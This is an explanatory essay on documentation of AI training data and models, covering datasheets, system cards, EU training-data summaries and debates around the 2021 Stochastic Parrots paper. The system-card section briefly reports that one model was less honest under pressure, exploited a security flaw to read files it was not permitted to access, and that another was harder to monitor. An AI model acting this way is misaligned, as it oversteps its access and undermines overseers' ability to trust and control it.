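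The index measures only openness. One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* covers the five largest sources of data that a company takes from users of its own products. Google scored zero on it. A company that named all five would earn the point whether or not those users had agreed to the collection. Information about a model's effects after release would do the most to connect disclosure with harm, but it is among the information companies are least willing to give.

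### System cards

Leading companies now publish "system cards", which resemble model cards but are much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Much of it concerns dangers that the 2019 template did not mention, such as the possibility that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or escape human monitoring.

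These cards contain some unflattering findings, so companies do not use them only to advertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a security flaw to read files it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. It also corrected a set of health-test scores nearly three weeks after publication because it had set up the test wrongly. Still, Anthropic ran most of its tests itself, and a reader can't know what a company left out.

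The cards give much less detail on the subjects that Gebru and Mitchell cared about most. OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that it filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic spends a paragraph describing a "proprietary mix" of internet text, public and private datasets and material generated by other models. It says it believes in fair pay for the people who rate and test its models but gives no pay rates, although pay is one of the standard datasheet questions. A test for social bias takes up about three of the 200 pages. Google DeepMind still uses the older name, "model card", and in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) it promised more information about training data and intended uses than its earlier cards had given.

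Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because a chatbot's developers also have no single error rate to break down by group. Many requests to a chatbot, like those to an image generator, have no one right answer, and the same chatbot may write a cover letter and explain a medical test. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe fair results for such a model in advance, because what counts as fair depends on the setting. They propose requiring both the company supplying the model and the organisations using it to follow set steps instead. A hospital or an employer would then do some of the work that Mitchell and colleagues had assigned to the developer.

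### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this documentation a legal duty. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. They must also prepare technical documentation, but they give it only to regulators who request it and share parts of it with businesses that build on the model. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour such private disclosure. It argues that private disclosure cannot build the trust and accountability that come from informing the public.

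Companies disclose more on the public form than they volunteer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out within a day of the system card and spends seven pages on the training data, which the card covered in one sentence. OpenAI discloses that it trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It collected web pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, used some customers' conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, and generated more training data with three of its earlier models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) uses the same form for its Gemini 3 Pro models, so readers can compare the two companies' answers.

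The answers are still far less detailed than a datasheet. Sizes are given as ranges, and all of OpenAI's fall in the highest one, which has no upper limit. The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. For the most important websites, it lists only types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". It does not name the partners that supplied private data, or state how much it paid the professionals who created examples for the model. A website owner cannot tell from the summary whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on their pages.

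## From documentation to a limit on scale

In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues argue that builders should collect less text, and never more than they can document, because text from the web is skewed and tests of the finished model cannot catch every resulting problem. A website owner who cannot tell from a company's training summary whether it used their pages might instead ask for a more detailed summary.

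### How web text becomes skewed

Bender and colleagues argue that Common Crawl's size, petabytes of web pages, does not guarantee that it reflects how people in general see the world, because some people drop out at every stage between going online and having their words end up in a training set.

Internet users are younger than the population as a whole and more likely to live in developed countries. The users of popular websites are even less representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys have found that between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's contributors are women or girls.

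Harassment drives some people off the large sites. The researcher Leslie Kay Jones documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the people who sent them. People who move to smaller sites may disappear from the data, because programs that collect pages by following links are less likely to reach a blog that few other sites link to. Bender and colleagues give the example of older people who blog about age discrimination.

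Filtering then removes more. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 with a classifier that selected pages resembling text OpenAI already considered good, including pages linked from Reddit. Nobody measured what else the classifier removed. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google used, excludes every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. One was "twink", slang for a young gay man, so the filter probably removed harmless pages by and for gay people.

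Training text also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's volunteers wrote more about police shootings and revised articles on earlier ones. A model trained before those changes reflects the older account until someone pays to retrain it.

Bender and colleagues conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than among the public, but the surveys they cite measured who the users were, not what views they expressed. The Reddit survey also describes the people who chose the links, who may differ from the people who wrote the linked pages. The more modest conclusion, that a large collection is not automatically representative, is hard to dispute. If men write 85% of a site's articles, collecting ten times as many articles will not change that proportion.

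### What bias tests miss

A company could train on skewed text anyway and then test the model for bias, as Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis products. Bender and colleagues value such tests but give three reasons why they cannot find every bias.

An auditor with thousands of generated passages usually needs software to judge them, and that software has biases of its own. Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, for example, gave higher scores to sentences containing words such as "gay" or even certain names. The auditor also has to decide in advance which groups to check. Most tests start from the categories in American discrimination law, so they could easily overlook others, such as caste in India. And people disagree about what counts as harmful. Men and women judge online sexual harassment differently, and the #MeToo movement changed many people's views, so anyone who builds a fixed definition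 into a test favors some views over others.

Documentation has the same weakness, because whoever fills in a datasheet must also know which groups to ask about.

### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues argue that documentation makes accountability possible, because people who know what went into a dataset can trace a problem to its source and try to correct it. Without documentation, they argue, people harmed by the data have no recourse. Here they cite data statements, datasheets and model cards, and say that researchers must adopt such frameworks. The paper does not cite *Gender Shades*.

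Builders incur "documentation debt" when their datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Bender and colleagues propose that builders count documentation as part of the cost of making a dataset and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget". In slides for a September 2021 talk, they gave this as their answer to "How big is too big?"

The paper recommends doing this planning early, before researchers become attached to a project. One exercise it suggests is the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. It cites archivists' work as an example of how much effort good data collection takes. Gebru had studied archivists' methods with Eun Seo Jo in 2020.

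This is a large change from 2018. A company could satisfy *Gender Shades* by reporting its error rates for each group and closing the gaps, and an obvious way to close them was to collect more photographs. A datasheet could describe a dataset of any size. The 2021 rule limits size through documentation, because makers who cannot describe a dataset properly have to make it smaller.

The limit on dataset size rises with the documentation budget, so a rich company could keep collecting data as long as it paid for enough documentation. The rule also rests on two premises that a call for datasheets does not need. The first is that documentation cannot be left until later, and the second is that the harm from undocumented data outweighs the benefit of the extra data. Datasheets for Datasets gives some support to the first, since it recommends that dataset creators read its questions before collecting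 anything, but none of the three earlier papers tries to establish the second.

### How much text can anyone document?

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, illustrates the problem. Suppose a person reads 15,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year, and a word takes six bytes. Google trained BERT, a language model it released in 2018, on 16 gigabytes of text, or about 2.7 billion words. Reading it all would take roughly 90 working years. Reading GPT-3's 570 gigabytes would take roughly 3,200 working years.

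But a datasheet's questions cover where the data came from and how its makers sampled it, and people can answer them without reading every page. Bender and colleagues do not say how thorough documentation must be, though this determines how much their rule would limit the size of a dataset. If "thoroughly documented" meant reading everything, even BERT's training set would be far too large, although it is among the smallest in the 2021 paper's table of language models. If it meant answering the datasheet's questions, the rule would allow very large datasets.

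A random sample of 1,000 pages will usually show what share of a collection is, for example, advertising to within about three percentage points, whether the collection has a million pages or a billion. But a sample that size will probably miss rare content. If one page in a million exposes somebody's medical history, a collection of a billion pages contains about a thousand such pages, yet a sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one. Software can search for known patterns such as phone numbers, but only if someone thinks to look for them. The difficulty of finding rare content is probably the best argument for a limit on size, and it fits a finding Bender and colleagues cite that larger language models are easier to prompt into revealing personal information from their training data.

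### Is size the right target?

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, agreed with most of the paper but thought it was wrong to focus on size. His *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) points out that a small model trained on bad text can be just as racist as a large one, and no easier to interpret. He worried that readers would conclude that small models were safe. When Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the size of the training data, Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that size is not enough to guarantee quality. He saw no reason to expect that a huge amount of good text, if somebody managed to collect it, would be worse than a small amount.

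Goldberg is right that most of the harms in the paper, including stereotypes and abusive language, are not about size, but he goes too far when he says this of all its concerns. Documentation debt grows with size because checking the quality of a larger dataset takes more work, and the risk of leaking personal data grows too. One reader who replied to him added that larger models are harder to study because researchers need several expensive processors just to run them.

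His other complaint was political. He took the paper to be arguing that models should reflect the world as its authors think it should be, and he countered that a model of language should include the slurs and prejudices in people's actual language. A model trained without slurs could not detect them. Another reader objected that the paper never proposes removing such language. That seems fair for its argument about data, since Bender and colleagues criticise C4's makers for deleting pages because of a single word. Still, somebody has to choose what goes into a carefully curated dataset, and the paper says little about who should settle disagreements over those choices.

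### Documenting datasets afterwards

Two projects soon tested whether outsiders could clear documentation debt. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels and other free e-books that had been used to train BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. The dataset's makers had described it in a short paragraph and six statistics. At the reading speed assumed above, its 985 million words would take one person about 33 working years to read.

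Bandy and Vincent compared the files without needing to read the books. They found that only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were unique, 98 files were empty and romance novels made up 26% of the collection. Hundreds of books carried notices restricting copying. Nobody had asked the writers for permission, and one writer said it had never occurred to them that a machine could read their book.

Bandy and Vincent could not establish every fact about BookCorpus. The makers had stopped distributing it, and the pair obtained it only through a security flaw in the makers' website. They could not fully explain why the separate book files held some 170 million fewer words than the combined version. They also had to estimate how many people wrote the books. Their figure of about 3,490 is wrong because the calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the corrected estimate is about 3,210. They call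 their datasheet preliminary, and it appeared years after the models, too late for the writers to refuse the use of their books.

The second project examined C4, which is hundreds of times larger. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found unexpected amounts of text from patents and US military websites, as well as machine-generated text and questions from benchmarks used to test language models. They also showed that the list of banned words used to filter C4 disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. This confirmed what Bender and colleagues had suspected about the filter, but the project's success counts against their claim that such collections are too large to document afterwards. Dodge and colleagues could examine C4 because Google had published the method for building it. They could not have done the same with GPT-3's training data,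 which OpenAI had not released, even if it had been smaller.

More recent collections come with documentation from the start. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, many times more than GPT-3's 570 gigabytes. Small models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text. Later that year the Allen Institute for AI released Dolma 3, a collection of about nine trillion tokens, with the code that produced it.

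These collections show that a dataset can be very large and open to inspection, but they do not fully meet the 2021 standard. Much of Dolma 3 comes from the web, so it still overrepresents the people who write most online, and most of the writers never agreed to the use of their work. The Common Pile handles permission better, but its makers compared their models with ones from 2023, which were well behind the best available.

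### From less data to narrower systems

The pause letter of March 2023 also proposed a limit on scale, under which companies would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2021 paper's four listed authors still rejected it, because they wanted attention on present harms. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful" meant, and it is similarly hard to decide when a dataset is "thoroughly documented". In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with the letter's call for watermarks to identify machine-made media, an idea they had raised in 2021.

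The statement also demanded that the law require companies to document and disclose their training data. This would make the 2018 idea a legal duty, but without the limit on scale. The statement refers to the 2021 paper, but its connection to datasheets and model cards is inferred from the demand and the signatories.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a different argument for restraint. Engineers test a product by defining its purpose and the conditions it must withstand. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can define these for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do almost any intellectual task, so nobody can properly test its safety. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

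The reasoning resembles the intended-use section of a model card and the datasheets for electronic components that inspired Gebru, though this link too is inferred. It goes further than the 2021 paper, in which Bender and colleagues accepted that a model might have many applications and thought that studying the likely ones could still reveal risks, even if developers could not study them all. Gebru and Torres treat the lack of a defined use as a reason not to build a system. One difficulty is that people already rely on general-purpose tools, such as computers, whose uses nobody can list in advance, and control the dangerous uses separately. A defender of their argument could answer that some AI systems, unlike computers, now choose their own steps.

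In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people increase as users give an agent more control. This is another limit on what to build, but it is based on concern for human control, so it would apply even to an agent with perfectly documented training data.

Bender still uses the data argument. Slides for a 2025 talk (Bender, 2025) list minimal documentation and accountability among the risks identified in the 2021 paper, along with environmental costs and misleading text. She and Gebru also raise concerns that better datasheets would not address. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), a lecture to humanities scholars, Bender urges them to speak out about exploitative labour and to resist calls to use AI in teaching. Gebru's recent arguments are largely about power. She told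 Gil Durán in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) that billionaires who warn of an AI apocalypse are really saying that they should be the ones in control.

### Models that ignored the limit

The leading developers did not adopt the limit. They trained on far more text than in 2021 and published little about it, and their models became far more capable.

Bender and colleagues (2021) doubted that work on ever larger models was bringing anyone closer to general language understanding, and suggested that researchers might have been "led down the garden path". Developers have since built systems that do a wide range of difficult work, which counts heavily against this part of the paper. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) adds that "stochastic parrot" described models trained only to predict text, and that today's models, which go through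 further training, are nothing like them. Mitchell's *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) defends the phrase as a warning against inferring intelligence from fluent language. The warning is sound, but the case for today's models rests much more on the tasks they complete than on their fluency.

Greater ability does not refute the data argument, because a very capable model can still learn from skewed text that nobody outside the company can inspect. But it does mean that people would lose much more under a limit on scale. In 2021 Bender and colleagues considered what people might lose if the field stopped building ever larger models, using automatic captions for deaf people as their example. They suggested that researchers might find other ways to improve captions, or could keep large models for that purpose while limiting their misuse. That answer is harder to give for everything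 that large models do now. Nobody knows how much of the progress since then required undocumented data, because developers improved their training methods over the same period.

Later harms do not prove that the limit on scale was right. DAIR's *stochastic parrots day* page states that many of the harms the paper warned about have happened, and mentions exploited workers who filter hateful content and an engineer who claimed that a chatbot was sentient. Smaller, well-documented datasets would not necessarily have prevented either, because the first concerns working conditions and the second concerns people mistaking fluent text for a mind.

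### Other roots of the 2021 paper

Some of the paper's best-known claims did not come from audits or datasheets. The parrot comes from an argument that Bender made with Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model trained only on forms cannot learn the meanings. They imagine a clever octopus with access only to the form of people's messages. It could learn which words tend to follow which, but not what they refer to. In slides for a talk to cognitive scientists, Bender (2022) presents this paper separately from the 2021 one and explains that she and Koller were responding to claims that language models "understand" language.

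The claims about energy come from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019). They estimated that training one language system, including an automated search through many possible designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. A single training run of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues added that this is unfair to people in the Maldives, who may lose their homes to rising seas while companies build the largest models for English and not for Dhivehi, the local language.

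Either of these arguments could persuade someone who has never seen a datasheet to oppose larger models, but neither leads to the rule that builders should collect no more data than they can describe. Even if language models understood every word and ran on free, clean power, their training text could still be skewed and undocumented. The documentation work therefore accounts for that rule, but not for the rest of the opposition to scale.
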